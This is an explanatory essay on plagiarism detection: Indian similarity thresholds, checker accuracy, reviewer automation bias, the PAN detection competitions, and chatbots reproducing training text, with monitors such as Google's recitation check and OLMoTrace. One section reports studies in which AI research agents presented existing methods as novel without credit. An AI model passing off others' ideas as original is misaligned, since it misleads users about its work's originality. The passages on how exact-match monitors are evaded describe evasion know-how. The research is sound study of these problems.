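The bands do not seem to have changed since 2018. The University Grants Commission's April notice *Self-Plagiarism* (2020) addressed authors' reuse of their own work, which the original definition did not clearly cover. Government answers to parliament, in the Rajya Sabha (2024) and in the Ministry of Education's *उच्च शिक्षा हेतु पत्रिकाओं के लिए मानदंड* (2025), still cite the 2018 regulations as the rule in force.

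In June 2026, NDTV's *UGC introduces tougher curbs on AI misuse and plagiarism in PhD research* reported stricter regulations, but the bands and thesis penalties it lists date from 2018. The possible penalties for supervisors whose students plagiarise do look new, though the report cites no official notification.

Universities may also be applying the bands to a different kind of score. Patrika (2026) reports that the commission returned the theses of dozens of doctoral students at a university in Bihar after investigations found more than 40% "AI content and plagiarism". The rules were written for similarity, so a figure that combines copied text with text a program attributes to AI has no clear meaning under them. AI-writing scores also have their own problems.

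### Should a number decide?

A fixed limit is defensible because it treats a professor's favourite and a stranger alike, and everyone knows it in advance. It is also cheap, which matters in a system the size of India's, where the education ministry has supplied checking software to more than 1,160 institutions. A university without a fixed limit may ignore plagiarism, or punish it only when the offender is unpopular. Virander Chauhan, then head of India's national accreditation council, called the regulations "a much-needed step in the right direction", according to Pesquisa FAPESP. *Upgrading instructions for authors of scholarly journals* also argues for defining plagiarism in quantitative terms, so that authors know what a journal will not accept.

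People who favor a numerical threshold for plagiarism don't agree on what it should be. *Plagiarism detection*, an essay on screening at the *Croatian Medical Journal*, mentions proposals of 5%, 10% and 100 words, and notes that medical editors have no accepted criterion.

The manuscripts at *Genetics in Medicine* show how India's bands might sort real papers. Of the 333 innocent manuscripts, 172 scored above 10%, and all of these fell in the band from 10% to 40%. That band also contained 56 plagiarised manuscripts, so three quarters of the papers in it were innocent. The seven manuscripts that scored above 40% were all plagiarised, but they made up only about a tenth of the plagiarised total. India's exclusions are broader than the settings Higgins and colleagues used, and theses differ from medical papers, so the figures for Indian theses will not be the same. Still, a rule should not attach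 a penalty to a band if panels would have to clear most of the people in it.

A fixed limit also makes equal treatment look easier than it is, because the score depends on the software. In the 2021 test that Foltýnek co-wrote, documents made from unchanged arXiv papers averaged 84.0% in Turnitin and 44.6% in PlagScan. With those scores, a student submitting the same text would lose their registration at a university that used Turnitin but wait a year at one that used PlagScan. For documents made from student theses, PlagScan scored higher. Its average would have required a revision, while Turnitin's would have brought no penalty. The regulations let each institution approve its own tool. Using one national supplier reduces this problem, but then every university shares the same gaps in the corpus.

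Sharp cutoffs also produce odd results. In a 60,000-word thesis, the difference between 40% and 41% is 600 words, or about two pages, but it changes the consequence from a request for revision to the loss of a year.

A fixed limit also gives authors a target. The Indian regulations require universities to open the software to students and researchers, so a student can check a draft, reword the highlighted sentences and check again. Replacing one word in five halved Turnitin's score for copied Wikipedia text. Citron and Ginsparg saw the same thing on arXiv, where some authors kept submitting new versions until the overlap note disappeared. The score drops whether the student has learned to paraphrase well and cite properly or only to hide a source.

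It is unclear whether penalties deter copying. *Genetics in Medicine* tried a gentler approach, publishing instructions in Chinese that explained its plagiarism rules. Before the change, 23 of 53 manuscripts from China (43%) contained plagiarism, and afterwards 13 of 31 (42%) did. But the instructions didn't threaten anyone with losing a degree, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of India's rules.

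Weber-Wulff (2019), who had by then tested plagiarism checkers for fifteen years, objects to deciding by score. In *Plagiarism detectors are a crutch, and a problem*, she told academics and editors to stop pretending that the software always catches recycled text and to read more carefully. In a passage that Mind Matters (2019) quotes, she accepts that the programs can flag problems but insists that a person must decide what is plagiarism. She advises starting by reading the text, checking odd references and searching the web for a few striking words. If suspicion remains, she recommends running two or three systems and reading their reports rather than taking the numbers at face value.

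The organizations with the most reason to promote a similarity threshold mostly don't. Turnitin names no acceptable score. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, has a flowchart for suspected plagiarism in submitted manuscripts that sets no percentage. It distinguishes copying large portions from copying short phrases, and has the editor write to the author. *Plagiarism detection* says a journal should never reject a manuscript on the similarity report alone.

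These objections apply to treating the percentage as a verdict, but much less to using it to decide which reports to read first. The manuscripts at *Genetics in Medicine* support that second use fairly well. Of the papers above the 15% threshold, 46% contained plagiarism, about thirteen times the rate among those below it, which was just under 4%.

### Whether people read the reports

All of this depends on someone opening the report. In 2019 the behavioural scientist Jean-François Bonnefon wrote that a journal had rejected his manuscript after its software flagged the methods, the references and the authors' affiliations. Mind Matters' *FAIL* (2019) quotes his complaint that a person would have needed two minutes to see the mistake. He inferred that no human had looked, and several other academics described similar experiences.

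Evidence from universities supports the same conclusion but is not much stronger. In *Software Is Not the Silver Bullet to Defeat Plagiarism* (Social Science Space, 2019), researchers who studied South Africa's public universities report that most used Turnitin widely but largely misunderstood its purpose, and that relying on it changed students' behaviour for the worse. *Plagiarism Detection Tools Offer a False Sense of Accuracy* (The Markup, 2024) describes improper use of the tools on students as routine. Neither source gives the most useful figure, how often a teacher accepts a wrong flag.

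The records of *Genetics in Medicine* suggest that its editors erred, if at all, towards leniency. The journal had accepted nine of the 66 manuscripts that Higgins later classed as plagiarised, although its policy was to screen every paper just before acceptance. In four cases the editors had noticed overlap with the authors' earlier work and asked for rewriting. Two were borderline cases of unavoidable wording, and three were published with a paragraph close to previously published text. These editors plainly did not decide on the score alone, but nine papers at one journal are limited evidence.

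A proper test would give teachers the same essay with different scores attached and see whether the score changed their verdicts. There is little direct evidence of this kind. Psychologists have run comparable experiments with other machines, and they use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced important events and recommended actions, and it was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it.

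Both errors have counterparts in plagiarism checking, where a teacher may treat a low score as proof that an essay is original or a high score as proof that it is not.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

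Teachers might do better than this, because a similarity report shows the matching source next to the passage, and comparing two paragraphs is easier than reading a mammogram. But teachers mark in a hurry and may read only the percentage at the top of the page, so they might also do worse.

### When most flags are false

Even people who check every flag become worse at spotting things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping images of other objects, roughly as a screener looks for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who rarely found one gave up the search sooner.

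Part of this could be haste, with volunteers pressing "no" out of habit and noticing too late. But a larger set of experiments by Wolfe and others (2007), *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found the effect hard to remove. It also found that volunteers could still tell targets from other objects as well as before, but wanted more evidence before saying "yes", so they missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms.

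Professionals show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same hundred cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

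For someone reviewing flags, the relevant base rate is the checker's precision, the share of flagged documents that are real cases. At *Genetics in Medicine* precision is 46%, close to the base rate at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 7%. If plagiarism were ten times rarer, precision would be 7%, close to the base rate at which they missed 16%. Combined with the software's recall of 85%, those miss rates would give an overall recall of about 79% and 71%, respectively. Nobody has measured these miss rates for plagiarism, so the figures only illustrate how a lower base rate makes more of the flags false and may also lead the reviewer to dismiss more of the true ones.

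This effect works in the opposite direction to automation bias. Reviewers are likely to accept a false flag if most of the flags they have seen were correct, and to dismiss a true one if most were false. Feedback should help with both, but a teacher who wrongly clears an essay usually never finds out. In the 2007 experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert later, when targets were rare. A journal could try something similar by adding manuscripts with known copying, and innocent ones with high scores, to its editors' ordinary pile. This would also provide the missing measurements of how editors read similarity reports.

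## Copied ideas in AI-generated research proposals

Rewording someone else's idea until the similarity score is low used to take effort, but a language model can now do it in seconds. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, an associate editor of a scientific journal describes handling more than 20 manuscripts that were AI rewrites of published studies. They followed the originals' structure, methods and even figures, yet their text similarity was abnormally low. Such low similarity is itself a small clue, because genuine papers share stock phrases with the literature.

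Someone presumably asked for those rewrites. But a model may also present an existing idea as new when its user has asked for an original one, and then even the user doesn't know the idea was copied.

### What thirteen experts found

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) looked for this kind of copying in 50 research documents written by AI. Forty came from a research agent that Si, Yang and Hashimoto built in 2024. The agent searches the literature and has a language model write research proposals, with instructions not to copy the papers it finds. In an earlier study, experts rated such proposals as more novel than human researchers' proposals. The other ten documents came from AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

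Gupta and Pruthi suspected that the earlier experts had missed copying because nobody had asked them to look for it. They told their own 13 experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and to search for the source. Twelve of them received five new proposals each and judged the three closest to their own field, often spending more than an hour on one. Two people, one of them Gupta, judged 14 examples from earlier publications. The experts used this scale:

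| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method corresponds step by step to that of one or two earlier papers |
| 4 | Much of the method combines pieces of two or three earlier papers |
| 3 | Clear similarity to some papers, but no exact correspondence with a few of them |
| 2 | Slight resemblance, mostly novel |
| 1 | Completely novel |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm them. After this check, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still scored 4 or 5. Including unconfirmed cases raises the number to 18 (36%). Only two documents received a 1.

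One of the copied proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate the uncertainty of a language model's answer. Its steps match a method that Lin and colleagues published in 2023.

| Lin and colleagues | The AI-generated proposal |
|---|---|
| Have the model answer the same question several times | Have the model reason through the same question several times |
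| Measure how similar each answer is to each of the others | Have the model judge how well each attempt agrees with the others |
| Treat the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between similar ones | Build a "resonance graph" of the attempts |
| Calculate uncertainty from the structure of the network | Calculate uncertainty from the structure of the graph |

The two texts share almost no phrases, and "resonance graph" is a new name for a standard object. A text matcher would therefore miss the correspondence, but a specialist comparing the texts can see it quickly.

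### Doubts about the 24%

The study's peer reviewers objected that people who presume plagiarism may see it where there is none, and that the experts never judged any papers written by humans. Gupta and Pruthi replied that a programmer who assumes a program has bugs will find more of them, and that others can then check each one. In their study, the source authors did this checking. They lowered the score by one point in a third of the cases and by two or more in another 22% (four documents), although they might be expected to see their own work everywhere. A cut of two points takes even a 5 out of the plagiarism range. The check removed weak accusations, but it also suggests that the experts' first judgements were often too harsh.

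Gupta and Pruthi had no control group, so they searched old peer reviews of human-written papers for complaints of copying that would merit a score of 4 or 5. They found such complaints for about 33 of 990 papers, with rates from 0.8% to 6.3% across four conferences. This comparison is weak because the reviewers were not told to look for copying and, by Gupta and Pruthi's own argument, such reviewers miss a lot of it.

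The sample also includes the cases that prompted the study. Gupta had first examined ten published examples and given six of them a 4 or 5, and any that kept those scores after the source authors' corrections count towards the 24%. Even if all six did, the other 40 documents would contain six confirmed cases, or 15%. With only 50 documents, chance alone gives the 24% a range of roughly 14% to 37%. The true share could also be higher, because a single expert judged each new proposal and may not have known the source.

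A substantial minority of these documents reused existing methods without credit, but the study can't show whether people do so less often. The figure also may not apply to current systems. In August 2026 OpenAI released computer-checked proofs of its model Astra's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A follow-up on research plans, *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), suggests that agents working in several steps copy less. But it relied on experts' novelty ratings without searching for sources, so it could have missed the same kind of copying as the earlier ratings did.

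### Finding the source and recognising it

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had a language model write 480 proposals, each a deliberately disguised copy of one existing paper. Other language models recognised the copying in about 89% of cases when given the source, but succeeded in only 51% to 69% when they had to find it themselves. Turnitin and OpenScholar, a system that searches scientific papers to answer questions, detected none of the 36 proposals they were tried on, which is still compatible with a true recall of up to about 8%.

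As with the plagiarism checkers, recall is the rate of retrieving the source multiplied by the rate of recognising the match. If recognition works 89% of the time once the source has been retrieved, the overall figures imply that the models retrieved it in about 57% to 78% of cases, so most of the failures came from retrieval. The "Semantic Resonance" example shows why, since comparing the two methods is quick but a search for "resonance graph" does not find the work of Lin and colleagues.

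The same difficulty appears in mathematics, where volunteers keep a public register of AI work on problems posed by Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 57 entries, up to June 2026, in which AI worked with little human help and nobody has identified comparable literature. In another 24, somebody identified such literature only afterwards. Problem 397 turned out to have been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the mathematical olympiad. The model may well have solved it independently, since a match in content doesn't prove copying. A failed search is also weak evidence of originality. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an experienced searcher found no earlier solution, but notes that nobody can rule one out.

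Retrieval has probably improved since Gupta and Pruthi's test, which used models from 2024. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the problem list had not marked as known.

A more basic weakness of the 89% is that all 480 proposals were copies, so the experiment measured only recall, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also tested proposals that were not copies. They disguised 95 new papers in four ways each to make 380 proposals, then ran novelty checks from several research agents on each proposal against a pool of up to 20 papers that included its source. They then removed the source, so that the same proposal was new relative to the remaining papers. They also tested 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent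 from the earlier literature and that researchers later published at least in part. The last column of the table applies the 24% base rate from Gupta and Pruthi.

| Novelty check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected without the source (of 380) | New ideas rejected | Precision if 24% are copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si, Yang and Hashimoto | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 25% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 38% |
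| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 89% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 95% |

The filter in the top row has perfect recall but is useless because it rejects nearly everything. It can also be too lenient. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes two ideas that the same agent's check passed as novel even though it had retrieved papers with similar purposes. The difference may be due to the language model used as the judge.

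Liu and colleagues' own tool, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into claims and compares each with the claims of the nearest papers. Its results and those of CoI-Agent suggest that a good language model can recognise a disguised copy with few false alarms. But the same model wrote the disguises and judged them, which may have made the task easier. The source was also among at most 20 papers, so the systems hardly had to search for it.

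### The PAN competitions

PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, has tested comparison and retrieval separately. Teams submit software, and the organisers run it on the same data. The plagiarism task ran from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2025 with text paraphrased by language models.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes 78,038 pairs of scientific papers. In 54,173 pairs, one of three language models had replaced paragraphs in one paper with paraphrases of paragraphs from the other. In another 18,939, a model had only reworded some of a paper's own paragraphs, which is not plagiarism, and 4,926 pairs were unaltered. Detection systems received both papers and had to mark the copied passages, so the task tested how well they could compare two papers, not whether they could find the source.

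The main measure, called plagdet, combines precision and recall and lowers the result when a system reports one copied passage in several pieces:

plagdet = F₁ / log₂(1 + granularity)

F₁ is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and granularity is the average number of detections per passage found. The organisers' best system, Linq, had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.58, giving an F₁ of 0.68. Its granularity of 1.15 reduces this to a plagdet of 0.61.

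| System | Recall | Precision | Plagdet, 2025 data | Plagdet, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| yukino (best team) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | not run |
| foshan-university | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| n-gram matching from 2012 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Linq and the two teams' systems turn passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and look for passages whose numbers are close. The n-gram matcher from 2012 found only 8% of the machine-paraphrased text, but the newer systems did worse than that matcher on the data from 2012. Linq did worse partly because it compares whole paragraphs and the older data contained shorter borrowings. Still, a system tuned to one kind of copying was little help in detecting another. In 2014 most teams scored above 0.8 on that year's data, and the organisers can't say whether the new task is harder or the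 new methods are too simple.

The reworded but innocent papers caused some of the worst errors. One of the organisers' own systems, based on Llama, flagged innocent rewording about twice as often as real plagiarism. All the pairs covered similar subjects, and the system could not distinguish a shared topic from a copied paragraph. Comparing two texts is therefore easy only for a capable language model that reads both. Measuring closeness of meaning takes much less computation but is much less accurate.

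The organisers concede in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) that the 2025 task lacked realism, and in 2026 they switched to retrieval. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models merge two to four papers into a new one, and teams had to find the sources among 100,000 papers. The models produced the 200 documents in the main set by merging one paper after another. They produced an extra set of 543 from a single instruction to synthesise three papers. The table shows the share of true sources among a system's first ten or hundred suggestions.

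| System | Main set, first 10 | Main set, first 100 | Extra set, first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLP (best team) | 85.4% | 96.3% | not run |
| ENGsTF (E5 + BM25) | 61.2% | 82.0% | 77.4% |
| BM25 | 57.7% | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 44.5% | 72.6% | 53.3% |

BM25 is a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It beat Linq on the main set because technical terms often stay the same when the text around them is paraphrased. JLP combined BM25 with a comparison of meaning. It searched for each sentence separately, which worked better than searching with longer passages. A merged paper takes sentences from different sources, and a query built from the whole document mixes those sources together.

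These results look much better than Gupta and Pruthi's 51% to 69%, but the task was easier. The sources were always in the collection, and the organisers had used language models to select documents that kept recoverable traces of them. On the extra set, which was not selected this way, ENGsTF's system found more of the sources but less often ranked a correct one first. Both sets drew on the same groups of arXiv papers, so this was a much smaller change of data than the return to 2012.

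Every system scored poorly on some documents in the extra set, and Greiner-Petter and colleagues doubt that all of these still contain enough of their sources to count as plagiarism. Even the main set has one document, on digital health tools, with no visible connection to its supposed sources on video production and image recognition. Neither set included any plagiarism-free documents, so the 2026 results don't measure false positives.

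### Whether an output monitor should look for ideas

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so a company that only wants to avoid copyright claims has little reason to search for copied ideas. Academic norms are stricter. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) describes a commentary in which Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik note that most plagiarism policies cover ideas as well as text. They consider plagiarism of ideas hard to detect and rules against it hard to enforce, and they hold researchers responsible for checking what their AI tools write.

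This makes the person who will sign the paper responsible for a demanding task. Gupta and Pruthi's experts sometimes needed an hour or more for one proposal in their own field, and a student using a research agent will know the literature less well. The company that runs the agent can automate at least the search.

When a monitor for research tools finds a match, it should show the user the closest earlier work and let the user judge, rather than block the proposal. Anyone may reuse a published idea with credit, and a copied proposal is missing that credit. A chatbot that withheld every known idea couldn't even explain photosynthesis. If the match is wrong, the user can dismiss it after a few minutes of reading, whereas blocking the proposal might lose a good idea.

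Even identifying the right paper is hard when only part of a proposal is old. Liu and colleagues took 160 conference submissions for which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. When that paper was among about 20 candidates, the filter by Si, Yang and Hashimoto ranked it first more often than any other method tested, for 47% of the submissions, but rejected about 80% of all the submissions. Picking the candidate closest in meaning to the whole proposal found the right paper for 37%. A tool would need to show several candidates, and users would have to read them.

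An agent that searches the literature can log every paper it gives the model, and a monitor can compare the proposal with those papers first. This is easier than searching the wider literature, but it would miss an idea that the model had memorized in training.

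## How much ordinary chatbot text already exists on the web

Copied wording is easier to search for than copied ideas, but a monitor's flags are hard to interpret without knowing how often chatbots repeat existing text when nobody asks them to. OpenAI has called such repetition rare. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure it for general-purpose chatbots, three years after GitHub did so for code. Whether the repetition is rare depends on how long a passage must be to count as a match.

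### Measuring the overlap

The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 harmless prompts for 15 tasks. The tasks covered creative writing, such as short stories and satire; explanations, such as tutorials and encyclopedia articles; and arguments, such as essays and film reviews. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google produced about 50,000 answers. To see whether real use looked similar, the researchers also analysed about 73,000 answers from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of conversations with chatbots.

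None of the companies disclosed their training data, so the reference corpus was 10 terabytes of web text ending in March 2022. It lacks newer pages and private sources, so the true overlap with the training data may be higher than measured.

For every character in an answer, a program found the longest string containing it that also appears verbatim in the web collection. The overlap rate is the share of characters for which this string is at least 50 characters long. An answer of 2,000 characters with one match of 60 characters and another of 140 has an overlap rate of 10%. Because a chatbot may repeat a phrase from the user's prompt, the researchers subtracted from each match the longest part it shared with the prompt.

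Fifty characters is a low threshold. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which is exactly that long and which anybody might write. GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f" occurs on only a handful of web pages. The overlap rate counts both, so it measures how much of the text already exists online, which is more than what the model has memorized. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum for a claim of memorization as 50 tokens, about 37 words.

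### Models and people

Between 7% and 15% of the models' text overlapped with the web collection. Google's Gemini models had the lowest rate and Claude 3 Opus the highest. The real conversations, which came from older models, had similar rates.

The task affected overlap more than the model did. Explanatory writing overlapped three to ten times as much as creative writing, probably because there are fewer natural ways to state a fact than to tell a story. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% overlap. Half of the answers to story prompts from Reddit contained no 50-character match.

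For comparison, Aerni and colleagues collected 1,000 stories and 1,000 explanations that people had posted on Reddit, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all newer than the web collection. The median overlap rate was zero for each kind of human text, while the models' medians went up to 7.5%.

The human film reviews nevertheless averaged over 7% overlap. The researchers checked the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 were copied from older IMDb reviews and 21 from other websites. They attribute the high average to this plagiarism, but 135 of 4,388 reviews can raise it by only about three percentage points, so reviews with smaller overlaps must account for the rest.

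Part of the gap between models and people may come from style, since chatbots write more formally and conventionally than people on Reddit. Memorization also seems to contribute. When the researchers asked each model for news articles about real events from before and after its training data ended, the overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The overlap for later events, which the models could not have read about, presumably came from stock phrases and background material.

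An instruction to write nothing that a web search could find lowered the average for the Llama models from about 16% to 6% and improved GPT and Claude by at least three percentage points. But the models still occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters, so a developer can't rely on an instruction alone to prevent long copies.

### What a threshold does to the number of flags

Most of the 10% overlap consists of short strings, so there is less copying than readers might expect from that rate. The table shows how many answers contain at least one match of a given length, and how many flags a monitor using that length as its threshold would raise per million answers.

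| Shortest match that raises a flag | Answers with such a match | Flags per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 characters | nearly all | nearly 1,000,000 |
| 50 characters | about 68% | about 680,000 |
| 100 characters | about 2.5% | about 25,000 |
| 1,000 characters | about 0.01% | about 100 |

The figure for 50 characters is approximate because it comes from a side analysis, in which Aerni and colleagues took one matching snippet from each answer that had a suitable one, 34,268 in total. The last row is also uncertain because it rests on only about five answers (0.01% of 50,000). Allowing for chance alone, the true number of flags could be anywhere from roughly 30 to 230.

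A threshold of 30 characters is useless because almost every human text also contains a match of that length. At 100 characters, the monitor raises 25,000 flags. If a reviewer could dismiss each one in a minute, the time Higgins needed for an innocent manuscript, reviewing them all would take over 400 hours. Many of the flags would be for quotations or standard code. The monitor would still miss a distinctive sentence of 80 characters, a haiku, any passage in which the model changes a word every dozen words or so, and any answer assembled from many shorter strings.

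At a threshold of 1,000 characters, a person could read all the flags in an afternoon, but 24,900 of the 25,000 answers with a match of 100 characters would pass. These could include a complete Shakespeare sonnet, at about 600 characters. A small change can also defeat a long threshold when the monitor requires an exact match. The longest prose copy that the researchers describe is a 1,170-character passage that Claude 3 Opus reproduced from Wikipedia's article on black holes. If the model had changed one word in the middle, neither half would have reached 600 characters, and the monitor would have missed the copy.

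Microsoft's limit of 200 characters for news articles lies between these settings. Its limit of 11 words for song lyrics is close to the 50-character row. Microsoft can use such a low threshold for lyrics because it compares answers only with known lyrics, and a small reference corpus produces fewer chance matches. The same threshold would be unworkable if the company compared every answer with the whole web.

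For six of nine models, the longest match contained code, although no prompt explicitly set a coding task. The longest reported code example was 1,024 characters from Claude 3 Haiku, in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Server configurations often look alike, so a long match in code is weaker evidence of copying than an equally long match in prose.

### Newer models

These models are all at least two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current chatbots with a comparable web collection, though newer studies cover parts of the question.

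In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models, Comma and DFM Decoder. The training data for these models is public, so they could search all of it. Each answer had at most 256 tokens. The table shows how often an answer contained a match of at least 50 tokens (roughly 150 to 200 characters).

| What the model received | Answers with a 50-token match |
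|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Sentences on subjects close to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9% to 41.4% |

The first two rows come closest to ordinary use, and their figures are of the same order as the 2.5% for 100 characters in 2024. But they come from base models, which have not been further trained to act as chatbots, and Barmina and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to chatbots. The matches were mostly harmless. For instance, models prompted with a sentence from an academic paper often produced an open-access licence notice. The high figure in the last row comes from OLMo 3, which mostly wrote programming exercises and code when given no prompt.

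Repeated use increases the risk. When the researchers drew ten answers to each everyday sentence, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences had at least one answer containing a 50-token match. A company that tests only one answer per prompt will therefore miss many prompts that can lead to a copy.

The most recent figures come from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in which current models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. At most 0.06% of the 13-word sequences in these two models' papers also appeared in the body of the original. The longest shared passages were mostly entries in reference lists. The results were similar for papers from 2019, which the models had probably seen in training, and papers from 2026. This is good evidence that the models were not reciting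 those papers, but the study didn't look for matches with any other text.

A plagiarism checker, which searches far more sources, gives higher numbers. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* reports iThenticate scores from August 2025 for three AI-written medical manuscripts. Excluding bibliographies, the scores were 26% for ChatGPT 5, 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14% for ChatGPT 4o, and no single source contributed more than 5%. The paper concludes that such scores would not alarm a journal, although two of them exceed the 15% threshold that Higgins and colleagues chose. The models had rewritten published studies, so ordinary answers may score lower, but the pattern of many small matches resembles the one from 2024.

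### Google's recitation check

Google has published little about the check that ends some Gemini answers midway with the code RECITATION. Its *Troubleshooting guide* explains only that the output "may resemble certain data" and recommends making the prompt more unusual. According to Google's developer reference, the response can also include citation information for the recited text. Neither document gives the length of match that triggers a stop.

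Developers have complained about the check for years, often because it stops answers based on documents they supplied. A post titled *finishReason* describes a legal assistant, built on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, that summarises the contracts and leases that users upload. The check repeatedly cut off the summaries, and users saw only a generic error. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a company had the rights to the documents it wanted to extract text from, but stating this in the prompt did not help.

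In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, a developer had processed 24,000 files from the US Food and Drug Administration's website before many of them began to fail. The check named a patent application as the source, although the developer wasn't using it. Presumably the application contained some of the same text, so the match may have been real, but the check identified the wrong source, as the free web checker did for 15 of its 90 paragraphs.

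Such posts can't establish a false positive rate, because people whose answers arrive intact have no reason to post and nobody has verified the posters' accounts. But the posts describe the same kind of error, and it still occurs with newer models. A log in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* shows the check returning an empty answer in June 2026.

When a chatbot repeats a contract that the user pasted in, the match is not evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues showed this by telling a version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. It succeeded equally often with both. Aerni and colleagues subtracted matches with the prompt, and a monitor could do the same. This would give up little protection, because the user already has the pasted text. The monitor could still catch the model continuing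 the document from memory, because the continuation would not be in the prompt.

The check may also have affected the 2024 measurements. Aerni and colleagues saw RECITATION errors from Gemini 1.5 and excluded answers that were missing because of errors. Their sample therefore left out any copied text that Google had blocked, which may partly explain why Gemini had the lowest overlap rate.

### Showing the match to the user

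OLMoTrace, a tool from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, instead leaves the answer as it is, highlights phrases that also occur in the model's training data, and lets the user open the documents that contain them. It searches all 3.2 billion training documents of the institute's OLMo 2 32B model, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in around four and a half seconds per answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

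The search is this fast because the index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary, repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 40 steps. Starting at each position in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that also appears in the data. It discards runs that continue past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.

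Many of these runs are ordinary phrases, so the program keeps only the most unusual ones. It multiplies the frequencies of all the tokens in each run and chooses the runs with the smallest products. Five common tokens with a frequency of 1 in 100 each give 10⁻¹⁰, while three rare tokens at 1 in 100,000 each give 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter run would rank higher. Ranking runs by length alone led to less relevant documents.

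It keeps runs equal in number to 5% of the answer's tokens, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. This quota is fixed and a match has no minimum length, so even an entirely original answer can have highlights, and the number of highlights is a poor measure of how much the model copied.

Finally, the program retrieves up to ten documents for each run and uses BM25 to rank them against the conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged the top-ranked document relevant in 63% of cases. In the rest, the document contained the same words but was not really about the same thing. The developers warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

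If OLMoTrace shows an irrelevant document, the user can dismiss it in seconds, whereas a false match in Google's check destroys part of the answer. But OLMoTrace would not stop a copied passage from reaching the user. It also requires the full training data, which most companies do not release. Building a 52-terabyte index for OLMo 3 took Barmina and colleagues 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. A large AI company could easily afford that for its own models.

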